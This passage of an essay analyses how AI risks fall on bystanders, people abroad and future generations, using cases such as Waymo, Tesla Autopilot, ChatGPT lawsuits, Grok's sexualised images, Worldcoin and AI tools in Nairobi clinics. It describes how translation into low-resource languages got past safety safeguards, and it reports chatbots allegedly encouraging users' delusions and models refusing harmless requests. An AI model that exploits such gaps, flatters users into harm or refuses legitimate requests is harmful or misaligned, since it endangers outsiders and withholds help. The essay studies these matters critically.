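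These ratings are opinions, and the responsibility score combines an actor's duty to address a risk, its ability to do so and its part in causing the harm. A high score for developers could mean that they cause most of the harm or only that they are best placed to prevent it. About 79 percent of the experts came from Europe or North America, and some had nominated themselves. The experts rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

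Panel members needed relevant work experience or publications, so most of the people the experts considered most vulnerable would not have qualified. Their exclusion matters more for deciding who should answer for harm than for predicting who will be hurt. Saeri and colleagues think disagreement about responsibility is largely about values and that more data cannot resolve it.

### The boomerang effect

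Beck expected the people who produce risks or profit from them to be exposed to them sooner or later, and he called this the *boomerang effect*. "Poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic", he wrote. West German farmers increased their use of artificial fertiliser from 143 to 378 kilograms per hectare between 1951 and 1983. Grain yields doubled, but potato yields rose by only 20 percent, and intensive farming often damaged the soil the farmers depended on. Rich countries exported pesticides, which then came back in the fruit, cacao and tea they imported.

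Organized irresponsibility would partly correct itself if enough of the harm came back to the producers, because they would take care for their own sake. But the harm that returns may be tiny compared with the profit. Suppose a product earns its 100 owners $50 million and does $100 million of damage, spread evenly over a million people, including the owners. Each owner gains $500,000 and loses $100, so none has a selfish reason to stop.

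The Delphi panel rated AI developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, mostly because of lawsuits, damage to their reputation and regulation. Developers are less exposed to the direct harms that users and the public suffer. An executive at the adapting firm might also have a stroke, but could afford a private doctor. For AI, then, the boomerang effect depends heavily on courts, regulators and customers penalizing developers.

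### Does danger still follow money?

Beck claimed that the spread of modern dangers would make class less important. The sociologist Dean Curran disputes this in *Risk society and the distribution of bads* (2013). His idea of "risk-class" is that wealth increasingly determines who can live in safer places and who has to stay where the danger is worst. According to a 2017 LSE review of his later book, he also faults Beck for playing down differences in how much risk people face.

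Both men can be right about the same city. Suppose air pollution makes 2 in every 1,000 rich residents and 3 in every 1,000 poor residents ill each year. Industry then grows, and the rates rise to 4 and 10. As Beck predicted, the rich have not escaped, but the gap has grown from 1 to 6 per 1,000. In the stroke case, everyone calls the same ambulance line, but a family with a car can drive to the hospital when the ambulance doesn't come.

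The historian Lawrence Culver makes a similar point about climate change in *Revisiting Risk Society*. Bavaria's government is already planning for changes in snowmelt and river flow, while Bangladesh has far less money to adapt and some small island nations may disappear.

Beck partly answered his critics in his 1986 chapter, which acknowledges that "wealth accumulates at the top, risks at the bottom", and that cheap housing is often near factories. He argued that people have fewer private ways to escape as dangers grow, since all classes drink from the same water pipe. That may hold for water, but people can buy their way out of many other dangers. He later moved much closer to his critics' position, describing climate change as both hierarchical and democratic and asking who has the power to shift danger onto others. *Beck's creative challenge to class analysis* (Curran, 2018) follows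 the debate from Beck's rejection of class to the discovery of "risk-class".

Beck can concede this without giving up his idea of organized irresponsibility, which does not depend on everyone facing equal danger. A rich victim also has to work out which of four parties caused her injury, although she can hire better experts to help.

Saying that everyone is at risk can hide who is more exposed. In the stroke case, callers with slurred speech were about 90 times as likely to be overlooked as the official estimate suggested. Cheryl Lousley, a literary scholar who also contributed to *Revisiting Risk Society*, objects that Beck's global language obscures power. She wants researchers to expose those who "own the means of manufacturing global risk". Beck replied that social theory had spent too long on how power reproduces itself, whereas global risks disrupt it. Disasters do sometimes bring down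 governments and companies, but that does not answer Lousley's question about who produces the danger and who is exposed to it.

Other critics think Beck generalised from rich countries. He was writing mainly about Western welfare states, where hunger was no longer most people's chief worry. Stefania Gallini, a historian who lives in Bogotá, found it bizarre to discuss his book in Munich, one of the safest cities in the world. At home she has to watch for open sewers whose covers thieves have sold for scrap. Kneitz's *How Well Does Risk Society Speak Beyond the Global North?* contrasts German and Chinese attitudes to traffic to show that ideas of danger depend on local history and norms.

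Beck later wrote that countries such as South Korea and China had reached modernity by different paths, and he published a special issue with non-Western perspectives. Kneitz welcomes them but thinks the theories are still rooted in the Western model. Beck's puzzle, for example, assumes that courts, regulators and newspapers try to assign blame and fail. Where those institutions are weak, companies may escape blame because nobody can investigate them.

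### A say for the "living side effects"

Beck thought that people who are the "living side effects" of other people's decisions should have a say in those decisions. He admitted that this would require radically reconstructing national and international law. His minimum conditions include ranking the interests of vulnerable people abroad above those of fellow citizens, which few elected governments would accept.

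The geographer Heike Egner doubts that people understand risk similarly enough to decide together. After the Fukushima disaster, Germany turned firmly against nuclear power, while France, Sweden, the United States and even Japan reacted more moderately. If rich countries disagree this much about the same accident, giving more people a say will not necessarily produce agreement.

Consultation could still bring in knowledge that the decision-makers lack. Had the ambulance service consulted an association of stroke patients before buying the software, someone would probably have asked whether it understood slurred speech. None of the four parties had a duty to ask that. The association would also need the power to get an answer and delay the purchase. Otherwise the ambulance service could ignore the question and later cite the consultation as proof that it had been careful.

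## What risks do bystanders bear from AI they never chose to use?

The stroke patient chose to call the ambulance, but other people are harmed by AI systems they have no dealings with. A self-driving car may hit them, or a chatbot's user may attack them. A stranger may use a program to make a fake nude image from their photograph, or a flaw in software they have never heard of may expose their medical records. In each case someone else chose to deploy the system, but that alone does not make the harm a transfer of risk.

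### Robotaxis on city streets

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its cars with human drivers. Through June 2026, the cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone, inside or outside the car, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

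The total can fall while crashes involving pedestrians rise, as in the earlier example of the redesigned brakes. Waymo's counts for each type of crash rule that out here.

| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
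| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The roles are the same as in the earlier robotaxi case, but Waymo's cars put pedestrians and cyclists in much less danger than human drivers do, so the company has not shifted risk onto them.

People in other cars have gained less safety from Waymo than the people inside its cars. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo were 95 percent less frequent than the benchmark for human drivers. Subtracting these from all airbag crashes, using Waymo's rounded rates, leaves about 0.24 crashes per million miles in which only another vehicle's airbag went off, compared with 0.55 for human drivers, a 56 percent reduction. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and the company does not publish who was at fault in them.

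These are Waymo's figures about its own cars, but they come from crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation. The most debatable step is an adjustment for the 32 percent of injury crashes that human drivers are thought not to report to the police. Without it, the human drivers' 93 pedestrian crashes would fall to about 63, and Waymo's 7 would still be 89 percent fewer. Waymo concedes that its figures benefit from its cars sometimes driving with nobody inside, but an empty car can still hit a pedestrian. The cars have not yet driven far enough for a reliable comparison of deaths alone.

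More driving could cancel some of the safety gain. Waymo writes that its service would have to increase total driving by over 80 percent before it caused a net rise in crashes. That threshold is too low, because if one Waymo mile replaces one human-driven mile, it would take about four and a half additional Waymo miles to cancel the reduction in crashes. The effect on safety looks worse if the passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, a comparison Waymo does not make.

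### Road crews on freeways

None of these figures cover freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction area on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A department spokesperson said the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, including on 18 May (Long Beach Post, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

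Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. But injury statistics leave out near misses, however often they happen, so the lack of injuries is less reassuring than it seems. A worker behind a row of cones depends on drivers staying out and has nowhere to go if one drives in. The department acted because of that risk, without waiting for an injury.

Whether Waymo transferred risk to the road crews depends on what its freeway driving is compared with. Its cars still run on surface streets, which can take passengers to most places. The freeway saves passengers time but adds a danger for the crews, so it transfers risk compared with the slower route. But human drivers also stray into construction zones, and without a rate for each, nobody can say which are worse. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*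 that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, its second such halt in California in 2026. The state's ban will last until the company shows that it has corrected the fault.

### A death beside a parked car

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, software that can steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

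In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. It was the first federal jury verdict on such a crash, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The jurors awarded $42.6 million for the harm and $200 million in punitive damages. The driver, McGee, had already settled with Angulo and the Benavides family. Tesla argued that McGee deserved all the blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

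The appeal was still pending in July, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that if the court refuses, they want it to cap punitive damages at three times the compensation, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million.

This crash followed from decisions by Tesla, which designed and sold Autopilot, and by McGee, who looked away from the road. Tesla gained a sale and McGee an easier drive, but Benavides and Angulo got nothing from the system. If Tesla could have made Autopilot slow down whenever the driver stopped watching, then selling it without that feature spared the company expense and its customers annoyance while shifting risk onto people at the roadside. But drivers also drop their phones in ordinary cars, and one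 crash cannot show whether Autopilot makes bystanders more or less safe over millions of trips.

The two victims also had no access to the car's records. Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it, and in October 2025 the judge penalised the company for "willful" violations. Bystanders with less determined lawyers might never have seen that data.

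### Attacks by chatbot users

Unlike a car, which injures people directly, a chatbot can harm an outsider only through what its user does. Several victims and bereaved families have sued OpenAI, arguing that ChatGPT encouraged or helped the attackers. Most of the claims below about ChatGPT's role are allegations.

James Gates of North Carolina says he fell violently ill and some months later, in September 2025, found a handwritten note listing substances and doses, some marked "lethal". The note began with reminders to clear all conversations and log out of ChatGPT. He is suing OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot fed his wife's suspicions about him and told her how much of a poisonous plant could kill. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence, so no court has found that anyone tried to poison him. According to Daily Pioneer's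 *US man sues OpenAI*, OpenAI says it banned the user and gave information to the police. Daily Pioneer dates the suit to 5 November 2026, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists it among those filed on 14 October.

Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then himself in Connecticut in 2025, when she was 83. That December, her heirs sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged "paranoid delusions" in him (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). They have to prove that the chatbot contributed to the killing. *OpenAI Sued Again Over ChatGPT's Role In Murder-Suicide* (Kang, 2026) describes a second suit, in federal court in California, which alleges that OpenAI's negligent design led a man to kill his mother and himself.

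Other suits concern attacks on strangers. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that the accused gunman asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. She argues that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to alert someone that the police might need to investigate, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. The accused has pleaded not guilty, and Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible, according to Futurism's *Warning Signs*. In April 2026 a woman in California also sued, alleging that OpenAI knew her stalker, a ChatGPT user, was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

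The February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most directly raises the question of when an AI company should warn others about a user. OpenAI acknowledged afterwards that it had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 and had considered telling the police. It decided not to because it saw no credible and imminent plan. Seven families have sued the company, according to Attack of the Fanboy.

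Courts have not yet settled the main legal questions. In pending cases, OpenAI and other chatbot makers argue that a chatbot's output is protected speech and not subject to product liability law. They also deny direct responsibility for their users' crimes. A California court is handling many of the suits against OpenAI together.

In all these cases, OpenAI decided how ChatGPT would respond, OpenAI and the user got any benefit, and the victims were exposed without knowing it. To show a transfer of risk, a plaintiff would also have to show that OpenAI rejected a safer option to save money or please users. A chatbot that readily agrees with people may keep them coming back, and if OpenAI knew that this made some of them more dangerous, it would be fair to say that it transferred risk to the victims. That description fits less well where the user only looked up facts available in any library.

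Reporting users to the police protects outsiders, but it also harms people who are wrongly reported. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 1 billion users are planning to kill someone. A detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the rest. The police would then receive about 100,000 reports, and about one in 1,100 would concern a real plan. Most of the others would be about novelists, angry people and people who are mentally ill, and a visit from armed police can be dangerous. Human reviewers could discard most of these false reports, but they would sometimes discard a real one. OpenAI faced this kind of choice with the Tumbler Ridge attacker and decided not to call the police. That decision spared a user and left outsiders with the risk, so it comes closest to a transfer of risk among these cases, even if it was reasonable given what OpenAI knew then.

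### Sexual images of real people

When a stranger turns someone's photograph into a sexual image, the harm is complete once the image is public. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok posted the results in public, often directly beneath the original picture.

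The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. It examined a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million, so the figure for children is extrapolated from about 100 pictures and could be off by several thousand. The *New York Times* used a narrower definition and estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

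The campaign group counted images, not victims. Its total includes images of invented people, and one woman may appear in hundreds of pictures. But even if only one image in a hundred showed a real person who had not agreed to it, that would be 30,000 such images in less than two weeks.

xAI decided what Grok would agree to draw. It gained attention and traffic, and its users got their entertainment, while the women and children in the photographs bore the harm. On 9 January the company limited image-making on X to paying subscribers, and five days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Since xAI could announce this within two weeks, it could presumably have done so before releasing the feature. Measured against that alternative, this is the plainest transfer of the four. The women could not avoid it by leaving X either, because anyone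 who had their picture could upload it.

### Flaws that AI finds in software

AI tools that search software for security flaws should make everyone safer, but only once the flaws they find are fixed. The program's maintainers have to confirm each flaw, write a fix, make sure it breaks nothing else and release it. Everyone who uses the program then has to install the new version. Until they do, the fix can help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong.

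Much of the world's software depends on a few volunteers. One example is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of phones, cars and other devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws at the end of January 2026, after a flood of reports, many of them written with AI. Fewer than one in 20 of the reports curl received in 2025 described a real vulnerability. The senders risked almost nothing and might win a reward, but each false report took the curl team hours to deal with.

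Better tools produce fewer false reports, but a real report takes longer to deal with than a false one. Suppose a volunteer has ten hours a week and each genuine flaw takes four hours to fix. If a company's AI reports ten genuine flaws a week, the volunteer fixes two or three of them, and after 12 weeks about 90 are waiting. Many security researchers publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, even if it hasn't been fixed, so attackers could soon read about the first ones.

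An organisation with paid engineers can keep up with bug reports produced by AI. In early 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude to search the Firefox browser for bugs and sent 112 reports to Firefox's maker, Mozilla. Mozilla confirmed 22 security vulnerabilities, rated 14 of them highly severe and fixed most of them in its next release. Mozilla had the staff to do this work, and the fixes made Firefox users safer.

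Whoever runs the search decides how many flaws to report and when, and may gain a reward, a reputation or a customer. The search clearly shifts work onto the maintainers. It is harder to tell whether it also shifts danger onto other people, because the flaws were there before anyone looked. A hospital's patients are safer if the hospital installs a repair in time, but worse off if the report only alerts attackers to a flaw that might have stayed hidden for years. The patients do not choose the hospital's software and will probably never hear about the flaw.

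### The danger of holding back

Keeping a safer technology off the market also endangers bystanders, who have not agreed to that either. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which modelled the release of self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers. In the model, releasing them early prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. By Waymo's own figures, human drivers would have had about 87 more crashes that injured pedestrians over those 271.3 million miles, and a city that had insisted on perfection would have to justify those injuries.

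This argument holds on city streets but not yet on freeways, for which Waymo has published no comparison. It never excuses a fault that the company could repair while its cars keep running elsewhere. Tesla's supporters make a similar argument. NetChoice, a technology trade group, joined a brief arguing that the Benavides award applies later standards to a 2019 car, and that such awards will discourage innovation and make consumers less safe in the long run. That might be true of carmakers in general, but to apply it to Autopilot, Tesla would need figures like Waymo's showing that people outside its cars are safer when the system is on. Tesla can also keep selling Autopilot after a damages award.

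For chatbots, the argument would need evidence that they prevent more violence than they encourage. They may well calm some people down, but nobody has measured how many attacks this prevents. OpenAI can also keep ChatGPT available while making it less willing to agree with a user who thinks his mother is plotting against him.

The argument fails completely for Grok's images, because letting Grok digitally undress strangers made nobody safer. Other programs could make such images, but Grok also posted the result under the woman's own photograph, where her friends could see it.

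Criminals can search for software flaws with tools similar to those researchers use, so a criminal may find next month a flaw that a careful researcher leaves alone. That risk justifies searching for flaws, but it does not justify sending maintainers more reports than they can handle. A company that can afford to search thousands of programs can usually also afford to send a tested repair with each report, or to pay someone to write one.

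## How does AI risk fall on people in other countries?

A pedestrian in San Francisco can at least vote for the people who regulate robotaxis, but people abroad have no such vote over the AI companies that put them at risk. A company may sell them a product it tested mainly in another language, or run trials and collect data in countries where rules are weak or slowly enforced. It may also release a model at home that criminals can use against people in any country.

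### Less safe outside English

Developers do most of their safety training in English and assume it carries over to other languages, but in 2023 it often did not. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts how Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English requests into *low-resource languages*, which have little text for models to learn from. The share of requests that got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 rose from under 1 percent to 79 percent. Attackers anywhere could use the same method, so the weakness endangered English speakers too.

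More recent tests of other models have found smaller gaps. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, on 75 harmful requests in English and five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 in the other languages. The failure rates ranged from 6.7 percent in Tagalog to 10.7 percent in Swahili and Bengali. If the model were equally unsafe in English, the chance of seeing no failures in 75 requests would be less than one in 1,000. The differences among the other five languages mean little, because each had only five to eight unsafe answers. Software also did the translating and judging, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba results.

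*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the internal signal that accompanies a model's refusals in English, then checked how much of it remained when harmful requests were made in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most pairs of language and model, less than 10 percent remained. The models seemed to represent what the requests meant without connecting it to refusal. This helps explain why English safety training carries over so poorly, though a weak signal does not necessarily mean the model gives a harmful answer.

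Models can also be too cautious. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages with over 1.2 billion speakers. Some models refused harmless requests in low-resource scripts, while others missed dangerous ones. Safety verdicts agreed across languages only 12.8 percent of the time. That figure overstates the inconsistency, because full agreement among 12 languages is a demanding standard. If the verdict in each language independently matched the usual one 84 percent of the time, all 12 would agree on only about 12 percent of requests. But about one verdict in six would then differ from the usual one, which matters to someone who asks in Tamil whether two medicines are safe together and gets no answer.

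These gaps shift risk only if developers could do better, and it seems they could. In *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), a safety method called Soteria reduced unsafe answers in languages with much, some and little training text. One model's rate of unsafe answers fell to 1 percent in Tamil, and another's fell to 5 percent in Hindi. A developer that skips such work saves money and leaves the risk with people who speak those languages.

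Tests on small or older models cannot show how often the best models of late 2026 fail. The direction of the gap between languages is better established, since the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found it to be consistent across studies. Tests on small models are also relevant because clinics and schools with little money may depend on small, free models.

A woman in Dhaka who clicks "agree" before using a chatbot has chosen to use it, so she is not strictly a third party. But she had no influence over how the developer designed or tested it, and she is unlikely to learn from the terms of use that its safeguards are weaker in Bengali.

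### Worldcoin's iris scans

Worldcoin, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises and in return gives them cryptocurrency tokens and a digital identity meant to prove online that they are human. Techpoint Africa reports that over 300,000 Kenyans were scanned, for about $50 in tokens each. Kenya's government suspended the project in August 2023, and the data regulator said the payments bordered on inducement, according to JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023).

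In May 2025 the High Court of Kenya ruled largely in favour of the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan civil society group, and four other organisations in their case against the companies behind Worldcoin (*Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others*, 2025). The court found that the companies had not properly assessed the privacy risks, had sent data abroad without showing that the law allowed it, and had carried on after the regulator told them in June 2022 to restrict their data processing. It also held that people had not validly consented. The companies had explained too little, and the judge wrote of "luring desperate and poor Kenyans with cryptocurrency tokens". Local agents had often installed the app and accepted the terms for people.

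RegTech Africa's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans’ biometric data after court ruling* reports that the court ordered the companies to delete the scans within seven days, and that the regulator has since confirmed they did. The court also let organisations sue on behalf of the people scanned, which matters because few people would hire a lawyer over a $50 scan to pursue companies based in the United States, Germany, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands. But the court awarded no compensation, and its ruling came almost three years after the regulator's first instruction. Kenya had had a suitable law since 2019, so the weakness was in enforcing it.

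### AI in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years' training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during a visit. A green light means no concern, yellow offers advice, and red opens a warning. The officer must acknowledge the warning but still makes every decision.

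In early 2025, Penda randomly gave the tool to half the officers in 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 of their patient visits. Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits. Officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. It is unclear whether their patients recovered better. On follow-up calls, 3.8 percent said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

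A second trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, mainly measured patient outcomes. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, there were an estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more. The reviewers linked no serious harm to the tool, though the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

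| | Worldcoin | First Penda study | Second Penda trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official approval | The regulator told the companies to restrict processing | Ethics committee, health ministry, digital health agency, county and research commission | Ethics committee, two counties and research commission |
| What people agreed to | Terms that agents often accepted for them | A general clinic form allowing research use of their data | A written form that mentioned AI |
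| What people received | About $50 in tokens | Ordinary care, with or without the tool | Ordinary care, with or without the tool |
| What the organisers gained | Iris scans for an identity network | Evidence of fewer errors | Evidence on patients' health |

OpenAI paid for the first study, chose the reviewing physicians and helped analyse the results. It gained evidence from real clinics when, by its own account, health workers were slow to adopt such models, and Penda gained a tool it could use in all its clinics. The Gates Foundation paid for the second trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis, so the trial's less flattering result deserves more weight, although two of its authors hold stock options in Penda.

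Patients may have gained too. An officer in Nairobi told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch a baby's possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. But Kenya's medical device regulator decided the tool was outside its remit. No device regulator had assessed the product, although the ethics committee had approved the research.

In the first study, the tool also recorded alerts for officers in the comparison group, but hid them from the officers. One of their patients, a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart, died. The hidden alerts had called for closer checks of the heart and lungs, and reviewers thought that showing them might have prevented the lapse in care. Without the study, the patient would have had the same care and no alerts would have existed, so by that comparison the study did not shift any risk onto the patient. But the organisers could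 have sent the most serious hidden alerts to a supervisor. Doing so would have made the two groups harder to compare, but nobody had asked these patients whether they would accept hidden warnings for the sake of a clearer result. An infant in the group whose officers were meant to see the alerts also died, early in the study, when officers could not reliably see the red ones.

### Exploitation and its defenders

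Exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of their weak position, and it can happen even when they gain from the deal. One defence against the charge is that refusing deployment also leads to deaths. Agweyu and colleagues note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If their best estimate held for all of Penda's 400,000 annual visits, the tool would prevent about 2,000 treatment failures a year, at a cost of four cents a patient, but the data are also compatible with 400 additional failures.

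That is a good reason to test the tool in Nairobi, but not to test it on worse terms than patients elsewhere would get. The second trial asked each patient for written consent and still met its enrolment target in under three months. Only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients declined.

Defenders also object that outsiders should not decide for poorer countries. Kenyan officials and a Kenyan ethics committee approved both Penda studies, and Kenyan researchers helped lead them. A foreign critic who wanted to ban the tool would be overruling these Kenyans. But officials may also want foreign investment, so their approval cannot stand in for the patients' own.

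Neither defence justifies Worldcoin's iris scans. Nobody's life depended on them, and the objections came from Kenyan organisations and a Kenyan court. The defences don't excuse a chatbot's weak safeguards in Bengali either. The developer could have offered better safeguards, even though a flawed chatbot may be better than none.

### Danger that no border stops

A country can keep out an Orb or a clinic's software, but banning a *frontier model*, one of the most capable AI models of its time, does not keep out its dangers. If Kenya banned an American model, Kenyans might stop using it, but a criminal in a third country could still use it to attack a Kenyan bank. If the developer publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them, after which nobody can recall them.

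In November 2026 attackers hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were continuing (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). If the attackers used a foreign model, British voters had no say over the laws its developer had to follow.

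Voters may have too little reason to regulate an AI developer in their own country. Suppose a safety measure would cost an American developer $1 billion and prevent $10 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over the world's population. Americans are about 4 percent of that population, so the measure would save them only $400 million. A government that considered only its own citizens' interests would reject the measure, although the world would gain $9 billion overall.

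But the harm may not spread evenly, because a rich country has more computers to attack. If a quarter of the harm fell on Americans, the measure would save them $2.5 billion and be worth its cost. So the government can protect foreigners out of self-interest, but only from dangers that Americans share, and self-interest gives it no reason to pay for better safeguards in Hausa.

### Whether an exposed country can refuse

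Beck thought that people in other countries who are affected by such decisions should share in making them. Two older treaties show how this can work. Under the Basel Convention of 1989, a country exporting hazardous waste must notify the destination country and wait for its written consent before a shipment leaves. The destination country can agree, set conditions or refuse. If an exporter ships waste illegally, its government must make sure the waste goes back.

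A similar rule for AI would suit trials and data collection. Under it, the American government would have had to stop Tools for Humanity from scanning irises in Kenya until Kenya agreed in writing. The richer country would therefore share the burden of enforcement. But the consent would come from the Kenyan government rather than the people scanned. The United States also never ratified the Basel Convention.

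The same rule would not suit the release of a frontier model, which can endanger every country at once. If every country had to agree, any one of them could block the release, which is the paralysis problem again. Countries would need a way to refuse collectively, such as a vote by a large majority, much as a city can refuse driverless cars without giving every pedestrian a veto.

Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a project that could do significant environmental harm across a border, such as a nuclear power station, must notify its neighbours and assess the harm. It must let people there comment on the same terms as its own public and take their comments into account, but it can still go ahead if they object. A similar rule for AI would require a developer's government to publish a model's risks to other countries and answer their objections before release. This could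 reveal a gap in the model's safeguards in Swahili, for example, in time to fix it.

The recent AI initiatives are weaker than either treaty. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, and both began work in 2026. The panel summarises evidence without prescribing policy. All UN members can speak in the dialogue, but they can't use it to stop the release of an AI system.

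The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 describes the risks of frontier models as "inherently global". It began with six governments and ten companies (Prime Minister of Canada (2026), *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*). The list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Signatories promise to publish the non-sensitive results of safety tests and to work on sharing warnings of serious incidents. They recognise that laws should make clear who is responsible when large-scale harm crosses borders, but the declaration creates no right to compensation. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and a French safety group complained that the declaration lacks force (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

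Under Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact, governments would agree that people must be able to control AI, that developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts must be able to check developers' work. Britain wants the G20, a group of large economies, to adopt it in 2027. Kenya has no seat of its own in the G20, though the African Union has one.

The table compares these arrangements by the four components of voice, from the point of view of an exposed country.

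| Arrangement | Told? | Heard? | Able to refuse? | Redress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel | Yes, before shipment | Yes | Yes | The exporter's side must take back illegal waste |
| Espoo | Yes, before the decision | Yes | No | None set out |
| UN panel and dialogue | Through general reports | Yes | No | No |
| Paris Call | Through published test results | Mainly as a signatory | No | Only a recognised need for clearer laws |
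| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Yes, about risks and incidents | Mainly as a G20 member | No | None proposed |

Kenya used its own data protection law to refuse Worldcoin, without any of these arrangements. It could do so because the Orbs, the agents and the people they scanned were all in Kenya. A Kenyan judge has no similar power over a developer in San Francisco whose model helps someone in another country attack a bank in Nairobi.

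## What is owed to future people who cannot yet object?

People in other countries can complain, organise and press their governments to act, but people who will be born in 2090 cannot consent, vote or bargain now. By the time they could sue, the company may no longer exist. They also differ from pedestrians and foreigners because today's decision partly determines which of them will be born.

### People who exist because of the choice

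The *non-identity problem*, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arises because choices affect who is born. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so parents who had conceived a few months later would have had a different child. A large policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or two, almost everyone alive is someone who would not have existed without it.

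Parfit imagines a society that chooses the riskier of two energy policies. This policy raises living standards for the next century but involves burying nuclear waste where an earthquake might one day release it. Centuries later, an earthquake releases the waste and kills thousands. The victims' lives were worth living until then, and they would never have existed under the safer policy. The choice was therefore not worse for any of them, though most people would still call it wrong.

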